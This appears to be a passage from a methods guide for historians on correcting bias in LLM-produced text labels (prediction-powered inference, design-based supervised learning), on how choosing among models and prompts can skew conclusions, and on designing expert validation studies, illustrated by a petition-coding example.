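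The correction made the confidence interval 36% narrower than the one from the 326 true genders alone, about as precise as 800 true genders would have been. The corrected estimate came within 0.008 of the truth, but this was partly luck. Its standard error, the typical distance from the truth over repeated samples, was 0.048, so another random 326 could easily have given −0.77 or −0.86.

### Correcting a share

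The correction is easiest to understand for a share. Record each label as 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't, and define the model's error on a text as its label minus the expert's. The error is 1 for a false case, −1 for a miss and 0 for a match. In any collection, the expert's average is then exactly the model's average minus the average error. The historian can calculate the model's average for the whole corpus and can estimate the average error from a random sample that an expert has labelled:

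> Corrected share = model's share in the unlabelled texts − average error in the expert sample

Suppose that the 500 paragraphs in the irony example were a random sample from a corpus of 20,000. The model had 36 false cases and 16 misses, so its average error was (36 − 16)/500, or 0.04. Suppose also that it labels 11.5% of the other 19,500 paragraphs ironic:

> Corrected share = 0.115 − 0.04 = 0.075

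The expert found irony in 8% of the sample. The corrected figure for the whole corpus is slightly lower because the model labelled 12% of the sample ironic but 11.5% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more irony.

The correction removes the bias even when the model is useless. A rule that never labels anything ironic gives an ironic share of 0 and has an average error of −0.08, so its corrected share is 0 − (−0.08) = 0.08, or 8%, which is what the expert found. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels the method is unbiased at any sample size, meaning its estimates are right on average over repeated samples.

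Correcting a trend requires a separate estimate of the labelling error in each period. In the 1650 and 1850 example, the average error is −4 percentage points in the first year, −1 in the second, and −2.5 overall. Subtracting the overall error from each year's share gives 8.5% and 11.5%, which preserves the false growth. Subtracting each year's own error gives 10% and 10%. The expert sample therefore has to contain enough texts from each period being compared, and Fang and colleagues advise dividing it by period from the start. With 250 expert labels from each year, the corrected estimate of the change would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for an estimate from the expert labels alone.

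### When the correction makes an estimate worse

Removing the bias can make an estimate less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives a formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

> Variance = q(1 − q)/N + (m − d²)/n

Here q is the model's share in the N unlabelled texts, m is the proportion of the n expert-labelled texts on which the model was wrong, and d is the average error. For irony, this is:

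> 0.115 × 0.885/19,500 + (0.104 − 0.0016)/500 = 0.00021

The standard error is the square root, 0.0145. For the expert's 500 labels alone it is √(0.08 × 0.92/500), or 0.0121. The historian would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model's 19,500 labels, because the model made 52 mistakes in a sample that contained only 40 ironic paragraphs. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term because the corpus is so large, so the correction helps only if the model's errors vary less than the expert's labels do. For a category found in 8% of texts, the model must be wrong on fewer than about 7% of them, and this limit is lower for rarer categories.

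A better model would give a very different result. If it made 8 false cases and 6 misses in the 500 paragraphs, the standard error would be about 0.008.

Researchers can also give the model's labels less weight when they match the expert's poorly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the best weight for an average:

> Weight = N/(N + n) × covariance of the expert's and model's labels / variance of the model's labels

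For the original irony model, the weight is 0.35. The estimate then starts from the expert's share and moves only 35% of the way that the full correction would move it:

> 0.08 + 0.35 × (0.115 − 0.12) = 0.078

| Estimate | Standard error | Expert labels needed for the same precision without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0.0121 | 500 |
| Full correction, original model | 0.0145 | 350 |
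| Weighted correction, original model | 0.0110 | 610 |
| Full correction, better model | 0.008 | 1,200 |

With adequate samples, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as one from expert labels alone. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) keeps the weight between 0 and 1, so a model whose labels tend to contradict the expert's gets a weight of 0. For the original irony model, even with the best weight, 19,500 machine labels improve precision only as much as about 110 more expert labels would.

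Researchers can also gain precision by keeping the probabilities the model assigns to labels. The label "irony" alone doesn't show whether the model gave it a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using probabilities instead of single labels can affect the precision of corrected regressions.

### The two main methods

Subtracting the average error in this way is called prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Design-based supervised learning, or DSL, which Egami and colleagues introduced the same year, applies the correction to each text. Every text keeps its model label unless the expert has read it, in which case it gets an adjusted value:

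> Adjusted value = model's label + (expert's label − model's label)/chance of selection

In the irony example, each paragraph had a 500 in 20,000 chance of selection, or 0.025. Dividing the error by 0.025 multiplies it by 40, because each paragraph the expert reads represents 40 in the corpus. A false case gets a value of 1 − 40, or −39, and a miss gets 0 + 40, or 40. These values make no sense for a single paragraph, but the average value across all 20,000 paragraphs is 7.5%, the same as with PPI. The full version of DSL also uses the expert sample to learn how to predict the expert's label from the model's label and other variables, such as the date.

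Both methods work for regressions. In the Stockholm example, the slope depends on several averages, including the average of gender multiplied by log income. DSL corrects each of these averages before calculating the slope. The correction therefore reflects how many women the classifier missed and what they earned.

Johansen and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference (PPI) and design-based supervised learning (DSL) on artificial data with a known average. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times, using the true values for about 100 of 1,000 data points. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 94.9% of the time with PPI and 94.8% with DSL, while intervals from uncorrected predictions never contained it.

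This guarantee holds only if every text has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for the expert sample. The chances can differ, since a historian may want the expert to read more of the paragraphs that the model labelled ironic, but the calculation has to use them. Suppose the expert reads 250 paragraphs that the model labelled ironic and 250 that it did not. At the error rates above, about 150 of the first group would be false cases and nine of the second would be misses, so the model would overcount ironic paragraphs in the sample by about 28 percentage points. A historian who treated this as a simple random sample would subtract 28 points from 11.5% and get an impossible estimate of −17%. Accounting for each paragraph's actual chance of selection gives about 8%.

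In practice, a sampling mistake is usually hard to notice. An expert who labels whichever pamphlets are easiest to read, or already transcribed, will probably choose ones that the model also labels well. The estimated error will then be too small, but the corrected share will still look plausible.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared PPI and DSL on four collections of short modern texts in English and German. They ran regressions with four explanatory variables, using labels from three large language models and a smaller trained model, and measured how far each result was from a regression on expert labels for every text. On average, PPI came closer to those full-label results than the small expert sample alone, and DSL usually came much closer still.

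On a collection about misinformation, however, DSL did worse than the expert labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not explain why, and agreement between the models and the experts did not predict it. DSL and PPI were both unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. DSL is still a good choice on average, but a historian should compare its result with those from PPI and from the expert labels alone.

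The correction estimates what the expert would have found after reading every text, so no version of it can remove the expert's own mistakes. The methods also can't help with measures that no expert could label. Johansen and colleagues give the example of scoring how innovative a text is by its similarity to thousands of earlier and later texts. For such measures, they recommend checking that the measure correlates with several established ones and is unrelated to things that should not affect it.

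### How often conclusions change

The Stockholm study shows what can go wrong in one case, while Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, estimated how often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 collections of texts, including tweets, news articles and British party manifestos, and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted the conclusion from the model labels as wrong if it differed from the one from the human labels.

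| Labels from | Difference found where the human labels showed none | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall rate of wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall error rate is the average of the rate of false findings and the combined rate of missed and reversed ones. GPT-4o's labels produced false differences between groups three times as often as random labels did. Random labels are unrelated to the groups, so they rarely create a difference, whereas a model's errors can be more common in one group than in the other. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by 41% on average.

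High scores only partly protected against wrong conclusions. On one essay task, some labels had a weighted F1 of 0.93 but led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict the rate of wrong conclusions, and a model could pass the alternative annotator test and still distort the results. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) likewise found that models with similar accuracy on standard tests can lead researchers to different scientific conclusions.

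Some features of the study's design probably make the error rates look worse than a historian should expect. Baumann and colleagues counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, so a p-value that moved from 0.06 to 0.04 counted as a false finding. Errors were most common near that threshold but also occurred far from it. About half of the comparisons divided texts by a keyword, such as tweets with and without "Trump", and the keyword itself may affect a model's labels. All the models tested are now out of date.

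However, 31% could be too low for historical texts. The researchers removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which made the tasks easier, and none of the tasks tested old language. The rate for a current model on seventeenth-century pamphlets could therefore be lower or higher than 31%. The evidence that errors often differ between the groups being compared is much stronger than the evidence for any single percentage.

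### Choosing the labels that give the desired result

A researcher who can choose among many models and prompts can also choose the conclusion. Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for choices that lead to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intends it. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses.

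These figures reflect the number of combinations searched more than the quality of the models. Each task had at least 90 combinations. If 90 independent analyses each had a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding would be 99%. A historian who believes that royalists were more ironic than parliamentarians runs the same risk by revising the prompt until the labels agree. Each revision may look like an improvement, and readers who see only the final prompt can't tell how many others the historian tried.

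The usual protection against selective analysis is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this works poorly with LLMs, because anyone can run an available model in private before registering the analysis that succeeded. It proposes preregistering for the next model instead, because researchers can't test their analyses on a model that doesn't exist yet.

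A random sample of expert labels also limits how far changing the prompt can move a result in a chosen direction. PPI and DSL both estimate what the expert would have found, so a large shift would depend partly on chance. Baumann and colleagues found that replacing some of the model's labels with human ones did not provide this protection, and the rate of false findings stayed at 30% to 38%. DSL greatly reduced it. A related method, which uses the human labels mostly on texts where the model seems likely to be wrong, lowered the rate to about 5% with only 100 human labels.

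The corrected analyses missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. This drawback is smaller than it sounds, because the uncorrected analyses found more differences partly by treating thousands of doubtful labels as certain. If 100 expert labels contain too little information to establish a difference, a wide confidence interval that includes zero is the right result.

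More surprisingly, human labels alone did better on average than any method involving a model. With 1,000 human labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found that the corrections usually improved on the expert labels, but they measured distance from the right answer, while Baumann and colleagues measured whether results crossed a significance threshold. Baumann and colleagues also split tasks with as many as 48 categories into yes-or-no questions, which must have created many rare categories. As the irony example shows, a correction can easily make the estimate for a rare category less precise.

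### When no single label is right

PPI and DSL assume that each text has one correct label, which the expert supplies. Nakamura and colleagues reject this assumption for texts with more than one defensible reading. Forde's line about the king's statue, for example, could count as irony or only as allusion. If both readings are right, a corrected share of irony is a precise estimate of how often one expert prefers the ironic reading.

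One proposal is to report a category's share of the texts as a range. The researcher marks the ambiguous texts and calculates the share twice, first counting none of them in the category and then counting all of them. Suppose an expert labels 40 of 500 paragraphs ironic, then rereads all 500 and decides that 20 could reasonably have either label, including 12 of the 40. The lower bound is 28/500, or 5.6%, and the upper bound is 48/500, or 9.6%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't shrink as the expert reads more paragraphs.

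Rereading 20,000 paragraphs for ambiguity is impractical, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models as a rough indicator of it. An expert then judges a random sample, and the researcher corrects the indicator with the formula DSL uses for labels. Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever another reading can't be ruled out, because marking too few texts can make the range misleadingly narrow, while marking too many only widens it.

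One study tried the method on 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches, to label whether each passage presented climate change as a security matter. Even with a codebook based on the academic literature, the researchers judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen passages ambiguous. Depending on how those 24 are labelled, the estimated share of passages that present climate change as a security matter could vary by up to 12 percentage points, before accounting for sampling error.

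Doubtful texts affect comparisons between groups even more, because they can push the two shares in opposite directions. Suppose that 10% of royalist paragraphs and 5% of parliamentarian ones are clearly ironic, and another 4% on each side are doubtful. The difference is smallest if only the doubtful parliamentarian paragraphs count as ironic (10% against 9%) and largest if only the doubtful royalist ones do (14% against 5%). The royalists are more ironic in either case. If only 8% of royalist paragraphs were clearly ironic, the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 7 points, so either side could be the more ironic one.

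Egami and colleagues proposed repeatedly picking one of several human labels for each text, recalculating the result each time and combining the results. Nakamura and colleagues object that this makes sense only if there is one right label and the annotators are unsure of it. Where several readings are defensible, the combined result depends on how many annotators favoured each one.

Their objection is sound, but bias correction is still needed with the bounds. The simple version of the bounds assumes that the labels on clear texts are right, yet many of the disagreements between models and the doctoral students were over texts on which the other two students agreed. The fuller version in their appendix drops this assumption and uses expert labels from the random sample to correct for errors on the clear texts, much as DSL would.

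The bounds can also be too wide for comparisons, because few readers would treat every doubtful parliamentarian paragraph as ironic and every doubtful royalist one as sincere. In the example with 10% and 5%, the difference is 5 points under a strict definition of irony that excludes all the doubtful paragraphs, and also under a generous one that includes them all (14% against 9%). A definition that includes allusions but excludes exaggeration could still change the difference, if royalists preferred allusion and parliamentarians preferred exaggeration.

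## Carrying out a validation study

Suppose two historians want to sort 20,000 nineteenth-century petitions into five kinds of grievance: taxes, land, work and wages, poor relief, and abuse by officials. They expect complaints about abuse to be rare. At three minutes per petition, reading them all would take one person 1,000 hours. Johansen and colleagues suggest coding by hand when a task would take at most tens of hours, and using an existing model when it would take hundreds or thousands. This project is large enough for a model, but it still needs expert labels. In the plan described here, both historians read and label the same 1,500 petitions, which takes each of them 75 hours.

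### The unit and the codebook

The petition is the obvious unit to label, but if forty towns sent the same printed text, the historians have to decide whether to count it once or forty times. They also need a rule for petitions with several grievances. One workable rule is to label the one that the petitioners ask the authorities to remedy.

Both historians then code the same 100 petitions without consulting each other. If a farmer complains that a tax collector took two cows for a debt worth one, one historian might choose "taxes" and the other "abuse". They could then agree that "abuse" applies only when a petition accuses an official of exceeding the law. They should test the revised rules on 100 new petitions, because they will remember their decisions on the old ones. If they still disagree often, the category is unclear, and using a model will not fix that.

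Ferrara (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI*, suggests asking whether a new research assistant could apply the instructions without further explanation. Ferrara also recommends an "uncertain" or "none of the above" option, because a model forced to choose gives confident-looking labels to petitions that someone should check.

### Separate texts for development and testing

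The 200 pilot petitions and 300 more form the development set. The historians can read the model's mistakes on the first 200 and rewrite the prompt as often as they like. Revising the prompt this way helped Fang and colleagues, who used a model to grade students' study goals. With their first prompt, alpha was only 0.22 on ten dialogues. The model scored seven of them one point too high, and it justified one of those scores by calling the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", although only specificity counted under the codebook. After they revised the prompt, alpha reached 0.89.

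The historians use the other 300 petitions to choose between two or three finished prompts, and then make no more changes. Fang and colleagues recommend using 10–20% of the expert labels to develop prompts, 40–60% to choose one and 20–30% to test it. The historians use two thirds of their labels for the test because they compare few prompts and need separate scores for five categories in two periods.

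All copies of a printed petition must go into the same set. If one copy serves as an example in the prompt and another is in the test, the prompt already contains the answer. The historians can also search for extra abuse petitions for development, where the texts don't have to be representative.

Next, the historians run the final prompt on the other 19,500 petitions, and only then draw the test sample. This order prevents anyone from adjusting the prompt to suit the test petitions. If the historians change the prompt after seeing the results, they need new test petitions.

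### Drawing and reweighting the test sample

Ferrara cites advice to check at least 100 hand-coded texts when coding occupations, but a random sample of 100 petitions would contain only about three cases of abuse. Johansen and colleagues report that researchers commonly use 500 to 3,000 expert labels when they want to correct bias. The petition project uses 1,000, half from each period, and oversamples likely cases of abuse.

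Within each period, the historians divide the petitions into three groups: those the model labelled as abuse, unlabelled ones that contain a word such as "constable" or "gaoler", and the rest. The chosen words have to suit the period. Ferrara warns that a search for "lynching" misses many early reports of lynchings, because American newspapers rarely used the word for such killings before the 1880s.

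The historians draw petitions at random from each group. Each petition they read represents a certain number in its group, which is its weight:

| Period and group | Petitions | Read | Weight | Abuse, according to the experts | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1839, model says abuse | 200 | 100 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 1800–1839, listed word | 1,050 | 150 | 7 | 8 | 56 |
| 1800–1839, rest | 6,250 | 250 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
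| 1840–1899, model says abuse | 400 | 100 | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| 1840–1899, listed word | 1,350 | 150 | 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 1840–1899, rest | 10,250 | 250 | 41 | 1 | 41 |

The experts found 156 cases of abuse in the sample, and the model had found 140 of them. Those raw counts greatly exaggerate its recall:

> Unweighted recall = 140 / 156 = 0.90
>
> Weighted recall = (120 + 320) / (201 + 415) = 440 / 616 = 0.71

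They also make abuse look about five times as common as it is, at 15.6% of petitions instead of 3.2%. The scores for the other four grievances need the same weights because the sample overrepresents petitions about officials.

Oversampling improves the estimate of precision much more than the estimate of recall. A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about 32 cases of abuse, and the standard errors of precision and recall would both be about 0.08. With this design, they are about 0.03 for precision and 0.06 for recall. The recall estimate improves less because it still depends on a few missed cases in very large groups. One more missed case among the 250 petitions in the last row would lower estimated recall for the later period from 0.77 to 0.70. Karjus also warns that small samples from large groups of unlikely cases can leave estimates imprecise. Without the groups of petitions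 with listed words, oversampling would hardly have improved the recall estimate.

### Keeping the model's labels from the experts

An experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) is a strong reason not to show the historians the model's label and ask whether it is right, although this would be quicker. Fang and colleagues list that approach as an option, with one model producing the first labels and people verifying them. In the experiment, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, crowd workers labeled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, with five workers per excerpt. Some saw GPT-4's suggested labels and others saw none.

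GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when its labels were compared with those of workers who saw no suggestions, and 0.79 when the same labels were compared with those of workers who saw its suggestions. The number of excerpts given the label for people who based their decisions on data rose from four to 19, which could change a study's conclusions. The suggestions didn't save time, and they also tend to make annotators agree with one another. High agreement between the experts therefore doesn't rule out this problem.

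A historian who is unsure about a petition could easily be influenced by a plausible label, though experts may be harder to sway than the people Schroeder and colleagues tested. Independent judgement matters most for these unclear petitions, so the historians should see only the petition and its date and place. They should also read the sample in random order, because a batch of 100 petitions about brutal constables would reveal which label the model had chosen.

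Once both historians have recorded their labels, they can look at the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order, and the model had identified some cases the annotators had overlooked. In a long petition, for example, a historian might miss an accusation in the last paragraph. The historians should keep their original labels alongside any corrections, and recheck a random sample of the petitions on which they and the model agreed.

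### Deciding what to do with each category

Fang and colleagues advise setting a target before annotation begins and basing it on what the study needs. Suppose the historians expect tax petitions to fall from 40% of the total to 25%. The measured share can also be calculated from precision and recall:

> Measured share = true share × recall / precision

If precision and recall are both at least 0.85, the model will measure a true share of 40% as between 34% and 47%, and a true share of 25% as between 21% and 29%. Even in the worst case, a decline from 40% to 25% would still be visible as a fall from 34% to 29%. A target of 0.85 is therefore good enough to detect that decline, but not one from 40% to 36%.

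The historians write down these rules before they see any test scores, and apply the first one that fits:

1. Drop a category if the experts could not agree on it in the second pilot.
2. Accept the model's labels if precision and recall are at least 0.85 in both periods.
3. Merge the category with another if most of its errors are confusions between the two, the research question doesn't need the distinction, and the merged category meets the target.
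4. Send it to human review if the experts can read all the likely cases in 150 hours.
5. Otherwise, drop it.

The results might look like this:

| Grievance | Precision, early and late | Recall, early and late | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.93 | Accept |
| Land | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.88, 0.91 | Accept |
| Work and wages | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.77, 0.80 | Merge with poor relief |
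| Poor relief | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.83, 0.85 | Merge with work and wages |
| Abuse by officials | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.77 | Human review |

Work and poor relief are easy to confuse, since an unemployed weaver might ask for either. The historians should decide in advance which categories can be merged. Otherwise they could try merging every pair and keep whichever merger produced the best score.

If the historians read only the 600 petitions that the model labelled as abuse, they would remove its false positives but find none of the roughly 176 cases it missed. If they also read every petition with a listed word, they would find about 550 of the estimated 616 cases, raising recall to 0.89. They have already read 500 of these 3,000 petitions, so one historian could read the rest in 125 hours.

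Even for an accepted category, the historians should use the test sample to correct any trend they calculate from the labels.

### Confidence scores and disagreement between models

Reviewing a whole category takes a lot of work, so researchers often hope to use the model to flag doubtful labels. They can prompt it to output a confidence level with each label. This is useful if the model is well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right.

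Models are often poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence doesn't match how often they are correct. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) examined 14 concepts and found this mismatch consistently. Ferrara advises against asking models for confidence ratings, and cites evidence that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words predict accuracy better. But Tichý and colleagues found one run whose stated confidence was well calibrated and another that was overconfident. *Beyond Hard Labels* cites earlier work in which calibration varied with the model, the task and the prompt. A historian therefore has to check calibration for each project.

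Researchers can use the expert sample to check whether the model's stated confidence helps identify its mistakes. Suppose that in a random sample of 1,000 petitions the model makes 90 mistakes and states low confidence on 100 petitions, which include 30 of the mistakes. Low confidence is a useful warning here, because 30% of those labels are wrong, compared with about 7% of the others. But reviewing every low-confidence petition would still miss two thirds of the mistakes.

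Reviewing only the cases where models disagree has the same limitation. If two models disagree on 1,500 petitions and make the same mistake on 4% of the other 18,000, this review misses 720 errors.

Either signal can help set how many petitions the experts read from each group, as the listed words did. Every petition still needs a known chance of selection, including those on which the model is confident and all the models agree.

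### Test sets that a model may have seen

Historians can sometimes save work by testing a model on labels that other researchers have published. Ferrara warns that the model may have been trained on such labels, in which case the test overstates how well it would do on new material. Researchers usually can't find out what a model was trained on.

The problem is mainly that the labels may be in the model's training data. A model trained on the text of a petition still has to classify it, but if a published catalogue sorts the petitions by subject, the model may partly reproduce the catalogue's labels. The historians could check for this by comparing the model's scores on petitions inside and outside the catalogue. New expert labels avoid the problem as long as nobody publishes them before the test. Tichý and colleagues keep their test data offline partly for this reason, though this makes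 their results harder for others to check. For a single project, it is better to publish the labels after the study and accept that they may be less useful for testing later models.

### Models that change or disappear

Companies update and withdraw their models, sometimes without notice. Ferrara recommends recording the exact version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", along with the date of access, because the model behind a general name can change. Fang and colleagues recommend logging every version of the prompt, with all its settings and answers.

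A change in the model version halfway through the work is especially dangerous if the historians process the petitions in date order, because the new version would label mostly later petitions and any difference between the versions would look like a historical change. Processing the petitions in random order prevents this. The historians can also run the same 100 development petitions at the beginning and end to see whether the labels have shifted. If the company withdraws the model after 12,000 petitions, they need to test the replacement's labels separately.

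Open-weight models avoid these problems because researchers can download and keep them, although they may be less accurate. Researchers can also use them when a licence forbids sending the sources to an outside company. With a commercial model, the most important precaution is saving the raw answers, so that other researchers can repeat the analysis even if they can't repeat the labelling.

Johansen and colleagues argue that repeated runs need not produce identical labels, because no one expects a research assistant to code thousands of texts identically twice. They suggest that a repeated run should change the final results by no more than about 1%. This is sensible for large categories, but a small category such as abuse could fail the test if only a handful of petitions changed labels.

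### Whether every variable needs an expert sample

Karjus argues that researchers with limited resources need not validate every category of every variable. If several variables belong to the same coding scheme and seem similar in difficulty and errors, evidence from some of them can reasonably inform judgements about the rest. Karjus adds that a study without outside validation isn't automatically invalid, though its labels are less well established, somewhat like those of a lone human expert.

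Johansen and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's labels against human labels in every project where people could code the texts, whether or not the researchers plan to correct for bias. Without that check, researchers cannot measure the model's systematic errors.

The weak point in Karjus's argument is the assumption that errors are similar, which researchers can't check without expert labels. In the petition project, the scores for taxes would have been a very poor guide to those for abuse. Relying on this assumption may also save little time, because a historian who has read a petition to label its grievance needs only a few more seconds to record whether the petitioners were women.

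Karjus is right that complete validation soon becomes impossible. With forty variables, many with rare categories, no affordable sample would contain enough cases of every category. A reasonable compromise is to require a random sample labelled by experts for every variable that supports a conclusion. A label that only helps a historian find petitions to read needs much less checking, because the historian will notice mistakes while reading. Researchers should mark any labels they have not tested.

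### What a paper should report

Drawing on the advice of Johansen and colleagues, Ferrara, Fang and colleagues, and Karjus, a paper that uses a model's labels should report:

- where the sources came from, what is missing from the collection, and how the researchers divided it into units
- the full codebook, including changes made after the pilot
- who the experts were, what they knew about the sources, whether they saw the model's labels, and how often they agreed before discussing their answers
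- which texts the researchers used for development and which for testing, and how many prompts and models they tried
- how they drew the test sample, with the size of each group and the chance of selection
- the exact model, its provider, the dates of use, the settings and the complete prompt, including any examples
- how many answers were unusable, and what the researchers did with them
- a confusion matrix, and weighted precision and recall with confidence intervals for each category and period
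- the decision rules, when the researchers set them, and what they decided for each category
- the main findings calculated from the model's labels, from the corrected estimates and from the expert labels alone
- whether the model could have seen the test labels during training
- where readers can find the raw answers, expert labels and code, and what the researchers could not share and why
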